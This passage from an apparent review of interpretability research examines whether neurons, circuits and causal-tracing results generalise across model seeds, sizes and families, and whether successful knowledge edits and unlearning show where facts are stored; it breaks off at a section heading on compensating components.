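Part of the difference between layers may come from how the matching works. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resemble one another, while heads in the middle are more distinctive. A head with many near-copies in its own layer will be easy to match in another model, even if the other model has nothing specific to that head. The score also fell sharply as prompts lengthened from 5 to 50 tokens, so the short sentences common in studies of facts may make models look more alike than they are on ordinary text.

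In the deeper layers, the heads that were hardest to match across seeds also tended to have more influence than others in their layer. A researcher who studied only heads that recur could therefore miss some of the most important ones. Seed stability improved substantially when Bali and colleagues trained the models with AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks weights slightly at each step.

They also found that the residual stream was much more stable than the heads, so two retrained copies may carry similar information at a given depth even though different heads put it there. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) similarly reports that the large-scale structure of a small model's attention heads recurred across four seeds, though the details differed.

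### Universal neurons

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for individual MLP neurons that recur across five GPT-2 medium models differing only in their seed. They recorded each neuron's activation on 100 million tokens of varied text. For every neuron in the first model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activation correlated with it most strongly.

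With about 98,000 neurons to choose from, the best match will always look fairly good. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a baseline by replacing the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of those neurons. The mixtures contain much the same information, but none of them is a real neuron. The score is:

excess correlation = the average, over the other four copies, of (best match among real neurons − best match among random mixtures)

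A neuron counted as universal if its score was above 0.5. As an invented example, suppose a neuron's best matches in the four copies have correlations of 0.90, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.81, and the best mixtures reach 0.30 each time. The average match is 0.86, so the neuron scores 0.56 (0.86 minus 0.30) and passes. A neuron with an average match of 0.70 and the same baseline would score 0.40 and fail, although a correlation of 0.70 is high by most standards.

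In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Size alone can't explain the higher share in GPT-2 small, because Pythia-160M is close to it in size.

The share of neurons that pass depends heavily on the threshold. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small at three points in training. At the last point, 11.3% of neurons passed with a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6. They counted matches with one other copy at a time and averaged the counts, so a neuron didn't have to recur in all five copies. At all three thresholds, most neurons had no close counterpart in a retrained copy.

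The neurons that do recur usually have a clear interpretation. The most common kind responds to a particular word or part of a word, and is mostly in the first two layers. Some respond to tokens that begin with a certain letter, and 18 of the 26 letters have at least one such neuron. Others respond to the previous token (for example, whether it contained a comma), to the position in the text, to grammatical features such as plurals, or to topics such as medicine. Separate neurons respond to places in Canada, Japan and Latin America. Gurnee and colleagues describe no kind that is specific to a single fact.

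Gurnee and colleagues also grouped neurons by what they write to the residual stream. Prediction neurons make a set of related tokens more likely, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and suppression neurons make such a set less likely. A few neurons make the next-token probabilities more or less even without favouring particular tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues raised the activation of one of these in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, the probabilities became more even, but the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They found a similar neuron in GPT-2 small.

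In all five GPT-2 medium models, trained from different seeds, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle layer onwards, and suppression neurons outnumbered them in the final layers. The pattern was largely the same in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The depth at which a type of neuron appears can therefore carry over to other seeds, other sizes and one other model family, even though few individual neurons do. This is one of the better pieces of evidence that findings about layers generalise.

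A universal neuron fires on the same text in several models, but that doesn't show that the models rely on it equally. Nandan and colleagues found that zeroing universal neurons changed the model's predictions much more than zeroing other neurons did, especially in the first layer. However, the paper describes the comparison group as "control" neurons in one place and as all non-universal neurons in another. The second description would mean that removing about 94% of the model's MLP neurons had hardly any effect, which would be very surprising, so the group was probably smaller.

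These studies do not rule out that facts are stored in stable places. If several neurons in one copy of a model together perform a function that a single neuron performs in another, a one-to-one search will find no match. But because universal neurons are rare, anyone who finds a fact in four neurons of one model should not expect four matching neurons in a retrained copy. None of these studies ran Dai and colleagues' knowledge-neuron search on models trained from several seeds.

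### From small models to large ones

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The task they studied in most detail was completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other tasks were choosing a pronoun, giving a year later than a stated one, and matching a verb to its subject. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the model's performance.

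The attention heads that performed a given function changed during training. In Pythia-160M, a head in layer 4 began copying names after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. A head in layer 5 predicted the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", until late in training, when a head in layer 11 took over. The model's performance remained steady throughout. A finding about one head can therefore no longer be true later in the same training run.

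The procedure that the heads carried out was more stable. On the John and Mary task, some heads detect that John appears twice, others use this to steer attention away from John, and a last group copies Mary or makes John less likely. To check each step, Tigges and colleagues compared the effect of ablating its heads with the effect of ablating everything that could influence that step. The first effect was generally more than 50% of the second, and more than 70% for the last group. This ratio changed little over training and was also high in the larger models.

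Some of this agreement comes from the design of the test. At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues included only heads that already showed the expected behaviour and whose ablation hurt performance. The high ratios are still informative because this selection did not guarantee that those heads would account for most of the effect. But the test can't detect a second procedure running alongside the first. One difference between sizes was that the circuit in Pythia-160M lacked the heads that detect duplicate tokens in the larger models. They also tested the procedure's stability on only this task, which small models can already do.

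Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. With only about six sizes, a correlation of 0.6 could easily be chance. Larger models also have more components to include, from 48 attention heads in Pythia-70M to 1,024 in Pythia-2.8B, so a circuit could gain components while becoming a smaller share of the model.

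Circuits in larger models changed less from one checkpoint to the next, but *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that circuits in larger models were less stable when the researchers resampled the prompts. The results are compatible because the first concerns changes in the model and the second changes in the data used to find the circuits.

Some abilities appear only in large models, so small models have no corresponding site to compare. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, answers multiple-choice questions. Chinchilla gave the letter of the right answer 68% of the time, while versions with 1 and 7 billion weights scored 25% and 26%, about what guessing among four letters would give. The 7-billion version did somewhat better (32%) when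 scored on the text of the answers, so it could identify some right answers but not convert them into letters.

Lieberum and colleagues measured how much each attention head and MLP block directly raised the score of the correct letter. Less than 1% of these components, 32 of the model's 5,120 heads and 13 of its 80 MLP blocks, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Copying the activations of all 45 components from a question with a different correct letter largely switched the model's answer to that letter. So a small set of components can control an answer even in a model this large.

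This set comes from the end of the computation because the method selected components that affect the output directly. One head in layer 24 had one of the largest total effects but little direct effect, so a search for direct effects alone would have ranked it low. It passes information about the correct answer to later heads, which then select the letter.

These later heads seemed to pick out the Nth item in a list, an interpretation that held for some changes of prompt but not others. Lieberum and colleagues captured the relevant part of the heads' attention in only three dimensions, and this three-dimensional version worked just as well after they changed the separators between the answers or removed the introduction. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, it recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the digits 1 to 4, the model itself did poorly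 and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads therefore respond partly to an item's place in a list and partly to the letters A to D.

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) compared four pairs of models from the same generation, with up to 72 billion weights, and found that the strongest effect of any single attention head was smaller in the larger model of every pair. Setting one relation's neurons to zero also did less damage to other relations in the 13-billion-weight Llama-2 model than in the 7-billion-weight one. If larger models spread their computations over more components, intervening on one component will tend to have a smaller effect, even when the model handles the task in much the same way.

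### Causal tracing in 17 models

Choe and colleagues' comparison of model families covers 17 models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) to models with 14 billion. They come from GPT-style, Llama and Qwen lines, along with DeepSeek models built on Llama or Qwen. For each model, Choe and colleagues took 100 facts that it completed correctly and ran three tests at the last token of the subject's name:

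1. Restoration is ordinary causal tracing, done separately for attention and MLP blocks.
2. Severing repeats the restoration with one type of block held at its noisy value, as Meng and colleagues did. If the effect shrinks, it depended on that block.
3. Knockout uses no noise. They set the output of attention or MLP blocks to zero in five neighbouring layers and measured how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens were still related to the subject.

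In the restoration test, early MLP blocks had the largest effects in the GPT and Llama models, while early attention also had large effects in the Qwen models. The knockout results were mostly consistent with this, since removing early attention did substantial damage in most of the Qwen models. The conclusion about early attention in Qwen rests on these two tests.

The severing test suggests the opposite. The table shows how much the restoration effect fell after severing the layers where it was most concentrated.

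| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

On this test, the MLP blocks matter far more than attention in every model, and Qwen's results look almost the same as Llama's. Someone who ran only this test would conclude that the GPT-2 finding holds for all of them.

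Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates attention because information can bypass the severed layer. That is possible, but early attention might instead gather information about the subject that later MLP blocks use to recall the fact. Restoring attention would then be enough to bring back the answer, while severing the MLP blocks would prevent recall, which matches the test results. If so, both types of block are involved in every model family, and asking which of them stores the fact is misleading.

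Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration test with 100 single-token names, and early attention was still more important in Qwen than in the GPT models. Combining the tokens of a name can't be the only reason for this difference, because these names have only one token. Attention may also process a single token in a way that later MLP blocks depend on.

One weakness of the knockout test for comparing models is that it always removes five layers, which is 31% of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers but only 10% of GPT-2 XL's 48. The test also measures whether the model produces words associated with the subject, not whether it gives the right answer. A model could still produce many related words after losing the fact, or keep the fact but produce few related words.

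Results also sometimes differed between models in the same family, and an average for each family would hide these differences. In the knockout test, the large drop came from removing early MLP blocks in Llama-3.1-8B but early attention blocks in Llama-3.2-3B. The restoration test, however, showed no clear role for attention in Llama-3.2-3B. It did show a contribution from early attention in GPT-2 Large, but not clearly in the other GPT-2 sizes.

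Choe and colleagues looked for a design feature that could explain the difference between families. They compared MLP block size, number of attention heads, attention type, tokenisation method and vocabulary size. None of these features consistently separated the models that relied on early attention from the rest. The families also differ in their training data. Several of the 17 models are close relatives, so the comparison covers a few families rather than 17 independent cases.

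### Localised in one family, spread out in another

Differences between families also appear in a task with no facts to recall. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions such as whether 1923 is greater than 1987, and all six were at least 98% accurate. The researchers took pairs of questions with the two numbers in opposite orders, copied the output of one attention head from the "Yes" question into the "No" question, and measured how far this moved the model towards "Yes". A score of 1 would mean the head alone produced the full change.

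| Model | Layers | Layer of the strongest head | Relative depth | Score of the strongest head | Score of the next head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 17 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 15 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 42 | 25 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

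The strongest heads in the four Qwen models are in layers 17 to 24 but at nearly the same relative depth, between 0.63 and 0.69. Relative depth works well here for matching models within a family. Gemma's strongest head is at a relative depth close to Qwen's but has much less effect.

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that a few heads do the comparison in Qwen, while many components share it in Llama and Gemma. The scores support this for Gemma but not for Llama, whose strongest head scores 2.6 times as high as the next one, a bigger lead than in any Qwen model.

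The argument about Llama depends more on a second test, which was used to find the first layer where the residual stream separates "Yes" questions from "No" questions. In the Qwen models, the separation appeared just after the layer with the strongest heads. In Llama it was already visible at layer 13, two layers below the strongest head, so that head may only strengthen a signal that other components produced. But the test used only the two directions in which the residual stream varies most, so it could have missed a weaker signal in earlier layers of any of the models. In Qwen2.5-3B, the two strongest heads in layer 24 also receive an important input from a head in layer 20, so the comparison does not begin in layer 24 there either.

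The families look more alike at a coarser level. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found the same broad division between layers in three sizes of Qwen3 (4, 8 and 14 billion weights), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B. The outer layers mostly preserve and pass on information about the words in the prompt, and the middle layers combine it into more abstract patterns.

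One test used sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same ABBA pattern with different words. A simple classifier learned to recognise the pattern from what a layer adds to the residual stream for one set of words, and was then tested on the other set. It worked best in the middle layers, where a similar classifier had more trouble identifying the words themselves. In another test, which skipped layers during maths problems, skipping middle layers disturbed later computation the most.

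However, the evidence that all five models are alike is thin. The comparison's summary gives only a tick for each model and test, so it doesn't show how closely the layers or effect sizes agree. The score for classifying heads came from ten maths questions per model. In the main model, the layer profile also changed when Zhang and colleagues included attention as well as the MLP blocks.

Even if the pattern holds, it doesn't conflict with the differences that Choe and colleagues found, because two models can both form abstract patterns in their middle layers while using different blocks to recall a fact. A finding carries over more easily when it describes a broader part of the model. The middle layers make up a large part of any model, and a researcher who wants to edit one fact needs a much more precise location.

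### Reasoning models, mixture-of-experts models and the largest models

Four of Choe and colleagues' 17 models were trained in step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek made them by further training existing Qwen and Llama models on text from its reasoning model, R1. In the restoration test, they largely kept the pattern of the models they were built from, with early attention contributing in the Qwen-based versions but not in the Llama-based one. The knockout results were less regular, and those for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-based version were inconsistent. Further training therefore seems to leave the site mostly where it was, as instruction tuning did for entity cells.

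In these tests, the models had to give a fact as the next word, so they could not reason first. A reasoning model normally writes many tokens before it answers and may recall the fact at any of them. Finding where the recall happens would mean searching the model's own text as well as the prompt.

Mixture-of-experts models complicate single-neuron findings because not every neuron runs on every token. Each layer has many MLP blocks, called experts, and a small router network sends each token to only a few of them. If the router sends the subject's name to different experts when the prompt is reworded, the neurons found with the first wording may not run at all. The models in the comparisons by Choe, Bhardia, Zhang, Tigges, Gurnee and their colleagues all use every MLP neuron on every token, so those comparisons cannot measure how often this happens.

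These results also do not extend to models as large as the largest current ones. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing of facts on models with up to 20 billion weights, Choe and colleagues used it on models with up to 14 billion, and the analysis of Chinchilla reached 70 billion. The companies with the strongest models do not publish the models' sizes, so the exact gap is unknown. For comparison, DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights, more than 30 times as many as the largest model in the fact-tracing studies and nearly ten times as many as Chinchilla. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion weights for each token, so it is closer to Chinchilla in computation per token than in total size.

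## Whether a successful edit confirms the location

Researchers often check a proposed location by editing it. If tracing suggests that a model stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle in its middle MLP layers, they change the weights of one of those layers so that the model answers "Paris" instead. If the edit works, they take this as confirmation that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues cite 14 studies that validate a location by intervening on it.

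Inferring a fact's location from a successful edit requires a control that many studies omit, making the same edit in other layers. If editing a different layer also produces "Paris", the first edit's success doesn't show that the first layer stores the fact. Suppose edits succeed 99% of the time in the layer that stores the fact and 96% of the time in other layers (invented numbers). A successful edit then multiplies the odds that the edited layer stores the fact by only 0.99 ÷ 0.96, or about 1.03.

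### How ROME writes a fact into one layer

The best-known edits of this kind use ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method that Meng and colleagues developed alongside causal tracing. It changes only the second matrix of one MLP block, which turns the activations of the block's neurons into its output. ROME treats this matrix, W, as a memory that returns a stored vector (the value) when it receives a particular pattern of activations (the key). To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes three steps:

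1. Run the model on short random texts that end with "Space Needle", and average the neurons' activations at the last token of the name. This average is the key, k.
2. Search for an output vector v that would make the model answer "Paris" if the block produced it at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that the key k now produces the value v.

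The third step has an exact solution:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) ÷ ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C is estimated from Wikipedia and summarises which keys are common in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is the intended output v. The output for any other key q shifts by Λ times (C⁻¹k)ᵀq, which is small if q has little in common with k. The change is called rank-one because it can shift the output only along one direction, Λ. It still alters the output vectors of many neurons at once, so a successful ROME edit is not evidence about any single neuron.

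The second step matters most for interpreting a successful edit, because ROME finds v by testing which vector the later layers will turn into "Paris". The edit can therefore work at any layer where the later layers can use the new vector, even if the edited layer never stored "Seattle".

On GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one for 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. Editing knowledge neurons did so for 28.7% of the edited prompts, up from 22.2% before editing. If successful edits confirmed a location, this result would be strong evidence against the claim that knowledge neurons store the facts.

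Meng and colleagues applied ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL and found that edits carried over to paraphrases best at the last token of the subject, around layer 18. This is close to where the tracing effect peaked, and they took it as confirmation that the facts are stored there. But both results are averages over many facts. If layer 18 is a good place to write any fact, the averages will agree even if the edit works just as well for facts whose tracing effect peaks at other layers.

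### Tracing and editing the same facts in GPT-J

Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing one fact at a time. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built for testing edits. For each fact, they traced the MLP blocks, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, for example to move the Autonomous University of Madrid to Sweden. They measured success with a rewrite score:

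rewrite score = (probability of the new answer after the edit − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before)

If "Sweden" went from 0.01 to 0.90, the score would be 0.89 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.90.

Many of the facts traced to layers outside 4 to 9, the range that ROME and similar methods usually edit in GPT-J, yet editing layer 6 worked for nearly all of them. Across facts, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score at layer 6 was −0.13, so facts with a stronger trace there were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers.

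Hase and colleagues also used regression to test what predicts the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added almost nothing once the layer was known.

These percentages need careful reading because the average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The published prediction errors imply that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32, roughly what would result if edits failed at the last layer and succeeded at the other eight. The 94.7% therefore seems to reflect mainly the poor results at the last layer. Within layer 6, success hardly varied, so there was little for tracing to explain.

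So the regression doesn't show that tracing puts facts in the wrong place. Edits nearly always succeed, which makes the regression a weak test of tracing. For the same reason, a successful edit is weak evidence of where a fact is stored. When an edit works at layers 1, 13 and 25, its success doesn't show which of them held the fact.

The layer explained less of the variance in other measures of editing success, but the tracing effect still added little. For the score on paraphrased prompts, the layer explained 27.9% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. The main result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when the researchers located facts by zeroing MLP outputs instead of restoring them. It held even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

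Noise in the traces may explain part of the missing correlation. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. A single trace that unstable would predict edit success poorly even if the true location mattered.

### Four other editing problems

Inserting a false answer may be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, which restores a true one, so Hase and colleagues tried four alternatives. They made each edit with ROME, MEMIT (a later method from Meng's group that spreads the change over several layers), and ordinary training restricted to one layer or to five. The last column shows how much variance in the rewrite score, in percentage points, was explained by tracing beyond the choice of layer.

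| Editing problem | Goal in the Madrid example | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original) | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.1–0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Make it give the answer it gives when noise hides the university's name | 0–1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0–0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 0–1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Make it answer "Spain" even though noise hides the name | 0.3–3.2 |

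Fact Forcing is the closest to causal tracing, since both start with a noisy subject and try to recover the true answer. It showed the strongest link, but only with ordinary training, where tracing added 2.7 points for one layer and 3.2 for five. With ROME, tracing added just 0.3 points.

The noisy prompt seems to create the link. Fact Amplification has the same target answer but a clean prompt, and its results resemble those for Error Injection, so the choice of answer is not responsible. It also matters little whether the edit raises or lowers the answer's probability. Tracing measures where it helps to restore information that the model would normally get from the subject's name. With a noisy prompt, an edit has to supply that information, whereas with a clean prompt it has to overcome information already there.

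Even for Fact Forcing, Hase and colleagues found that always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the trace to choose the layer. Knowing the general region is useful, but the trace of an individual fact adds little.

### What happens to the old fact

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing address different questions: where a model carries information about a fact, and where a change would best alter the answer. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers, so many layers could store a fact even though only some do.

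This partly fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact equally well, though the edits also worked well outside the middle layers. The conjecture would explain why edits succeed in so many places, but it would also mean that a successful edit shows only that a layer can store a fact, which leaves open where training put it.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found direct evidence of overriding. They looked for a small set of weights in the edited matrix that would undo an edit when set to zero. For each combination of model and editing method, they trained one mask to select these weights, using 3,000 edits, and tested it on 1,700 edits to other facts with the same ten relations. The models were GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2 (3 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion).

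Zeroing 10–15% of the edited layer's weights made the old answer more probable than the new one again for 68–82% of the unseen ROME edits and 70–78% of the unseen MEMIT edits. If the edit had destroyed the only copy of the old fact, removing weights could not have brought it back.

Holmov and colleagues trained the mask to prefer the old answers, so it might have learned to favour common answers to the ten relations. However, the model's top prediction also matched the unedited model's for 60–78% of the unseen edits, which would be hard to achieve by guessing common answers. Holmov and colleagues attribute the override to later attention layers, which give too much weight to the edited signal. This overweighting would also help explain why edits often fail on synonyms and reversed relations.

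Further training also seems to erase edited facts more easily than facts that a model learned in its main training. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports this difference and suggests that it arises because an edit is concentrated in one layer, while an ordinary fact is spread over several. If so, the edit itself creates the localisation that researchers take its success to confirm.

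Niu and colleagues accept the tracing results but reject a broader conclusion that Hase and colleagues drew from them, that understanding a model's mechanism may not help one change its behaviour. They blame ROME's restriction to MLP blocks, which leaves out the attention stage that Meng and colleagues themselves described. They argue that a real edit would have to take the whole circuit into account.

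That is a fair criticism of ROME, and Hase and colleagues' experiments can't rule it out because they edited only MLP weights. But Niu and colleagues did not build an editor that changes a whole circuit, so circuit-level editing remains a proposal. Editing attention instead of MLP blocks does not solve the problem by itself.

### Editing random attention heads

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested attention heads with the missing control. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's first Llama that Stanford researchers trained to follow instructions. An earlier method, inference-time intervention, had selected the 16 of the model's 1,024 heads whose outputs best allowed a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones. Shifting those outputs towards the average for true answers made the model more truthful.

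Wang and Veitch applied the same kind of shift to 16 random heads, repeated this with 16 different random selections, and found that shifting the chosen heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). This control at first supported the location, but the method computes the shift from the same activations it uses to choose the heads. In a head that barely separates true from false answers, the shift may be mostly noise, so the random heads may have received worse edits.

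To remove this disadvantage, they searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They used pairs of true and false answers to train a small change to the heads' contribution, so that the model would favour the true ones. Editing the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training the attention output weights throughout the model. But editing the random heads often worked just as well, which weakens what would otherwise look like excellent evidence that truthfulness sits in the chosen heads.

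Sixteen heads might give the edit too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Editing five of these was as effective as the full training, and the classifier had not done well on any of the five. So even an edit to one head out of 1,024 can fully control a behaviour without showing that the behaviour is located there.

The chosen heads still had a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have some connection to how the model ranks given answers. The study also covers only one model and one broad behaviour, and a broad behaviour may be easier to control from many places than a single fact. Training the edit adds information from thousands of example answers, so the edit tests what a head can be made to do more than what it already does, though ROME's optimised vector has the same limitation.

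Wang and Veitch argue that a localisation claim is useful only if edits at the claimed location work better than edits at a random one. Stronger claims, such as that one could monitor truthfulness by watching a few heads, would require the location to be unique or at least necessary.

### Layer sweeps in newer models

Studies of newer models still use tracing to choose where to edit, and they still use edit success to infer where facts are stored. *Moir* (2026) traced facts in Llama-3.1-8B to a peak at layer 4 and chose to edit layers 2 to 7. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) edited medical facts at four depths in two Llama models and one Qwen model, found that editing layers 4 to 8 worked best, and concluded that medical knowledge is stored mainly in shallow layers.

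The best layer can depend on the measure, though. *LSTMem* (2026) edited three bands of eight layers in Qwen3.5-2B. Edits in deeper layers gave better recall of the new facts but did more damage to existing ones. The score that balances the two was highest in the middle band. Someone inferring storage from edits could therefore place these facts in either the deep or the middle layers.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that edits nearly always succeeded, as they had in GPT-J. In Google's Gemma3, edits to the last three layers scored 94.8% on the targeted prompts, and edits to layers chosen by tracing scored 95.2%. The gap was wider on a harder test of whether the edits generalised (70.9% against 75.0%), so tracing may help somewhat on harder tests.

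In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) compared tracing and editing in models that fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They used MEMIT to edit four neighbouring layers at a time. In one such model, LLaDA, the tracing effect and edit success rose and fell together across layers (rank correlation 0.98), but in another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33. Two other ways of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so unreliable tracing probably does not explain the difference. In Dream, edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had already fallen.

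These correlations compare averages across layers, so even the correlation of 0.98 does not show that tracing can pick the best layer for an individual fact. The best layers to edit also varied between models: 1 to 4 in Llama-3-8B, 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B, and 4 to 7 in both LLaDA and Dream. Dream's best layers differed from Qwen2.5's even though Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights. Park and Jo chose where to edit by measuring edit success directly.

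Model families can also differ in whether it helps to restrict an edit to a located region. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) edited models to correct failures in agent tasks. Editing 8 of Qwen's 36 layers was enough, but Gemma needed a wider band. The study proposed that this depended on how similarly a model represents the behaviour and the style of the text. OLMo-3 did not fit that explanation, because it resembled Qwen on this measure but responded to edits like Gemma.

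### Unlearning as a harder test

Location may matter more when the aim is to remove a fact completely. Unlearning methods try to remove information, such as someone's phone number, so that rewording the question or training the model a little more does not bring it back. This is harder than changing one answer, so the difference in results between a good location and a bad one can be larger.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, compared several ways of choosing which weights to train in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. One task was to change the sport that the model associates with each of 16 or 64 athletes. They preferred to train the MLP layers where a simple classifier can first read an athlete's sport from the model's activations, which they called the fact-lookup stage. They compared this with training components chosen by causal tracing, random components,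 or the whole model. The lookup, tracing and random sets had the same number of weights, so the number of weights trained can't explain the differences between them.

When Guo and colleagues switched to multiple-choice questions, the models edited at the lookup stage gave the new answer more often than the others, by more than 40%. They then retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits at the lookup stage. Guo and colleagues suggest that causal tracing tends to select components that turn a fact into an answer, so editing them leaves the fact available by other routes.

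This is a good reply to the view that localisation never helps editing, because it includes the missing control and the location made a large difference on these tests. The results also support Hase and colleagues' view that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, since edits based on tracing often did no better than training the whole model.

The advantage did not extend to the task of changing the sport of every athlete in, say, basketball, where most locations performed about equally. The retraining test was informative only for the task with individual athletes, because the facts in the other tasks were either too easy or too hard to relearn. Guo and colleagues also report that, after edits at the lookup stage, classifiers detected less trace of the old sport in the early layers. This result was partly inevitable, because an edit to later layers cannot change the information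 a classifier gets from earlier ones.

Other comparisons vary the method as well as the location. *CLUE* (2025) reports that unlearning methods that first locate the relevant weights preserve more of a model's general abilities than methods that train the model without locating them. But the two groups also differ in how they change the weights, and changing fewer weights might preserve more abilities wherever those weights are.

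All these studies have to infer where the model stored a fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *LACUNA* by choosing the location in advance. They trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on invented people's details, such as email addresses and driver's licence numbers. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a separate, randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Training on a person's details could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. An unlearning method should therefore change only the weights assigned to the groups whose details it is meant to remove.

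Existing methods for removing information did well when judged by the models' answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could recover the information. This is the clearest demonstration that an edit can look successful without changing the weights that store the fact. When Boglioni and colleagues applied a simple training method to the correct weights, it removed the information much more thoroughly and resisted the attacks.

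The planted facts are an artificial case because ordinary training does not confine a fact to a random 5% of the weights. It might spread the same facts over far more weights, leaving no small location for an unlearning method to find.

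## Backup components and neurons that act in groups

If a model spreads a fact over many weights, removing one component may hardly change the answer, even though that component normally helps to produce it. The remaining components may be enough, or later ones may make up for the loss. Testing one component at a time can also make a neuron that helps with many kinds of text seem more important than it is.

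### Six neurons that support one answer

Before a model produces probabilities, it gives each possible next word a score called a logit. Suppose the only two possible answers are "Dublin" and "Cork". Six neurons each add 1 to the logit of "Dublin", and the rest of the model favours "Cork" by 2.5, so "Dublin" leads by 3.5. The table shows what happens as a researcher removes the neurons.

| Neurons removed | Lead of "Dublin" | Probability of "Dublin" | Answer |
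|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 97% | Dublin |
| 1 | 2.5 | 92% | Dublin |
| 2 | 1.5 | 82% | Dublin |
| 3 | 0.5 | 62% | Dublin |
| 4 | −0.5 | 38% | Cork |

Removing any one of the six neurons leaves the answer unchanged, but removing four flips it. A researcher who tested the neurons one at a time and recorded only the answer would conclude that none of them matters. Measuring the answer's probability helps, but testing neurons one at a time still understates their combined effect. Removing a single neuron lowers the probability by about 5 percentage points, and the six individual drops add up to 28 points, whereas removing all six together lowers it by 89.

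The same neurons can also look more important than they are. On another prompt, the rest of the model might favour "Cork" by 5.5, which leaves "Dublin" ahead by only 0.5. Removing any one of the six now flips the answer, so a researcher who tested only one could report that it alone holds the fact. The neurons do the same thing on both prompts, and only the size of the lead differs. The relation neurons in Llama-2 showed similar redundancy, since many answers survived the loss of either of two groups but not both.

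### Later components that compensate

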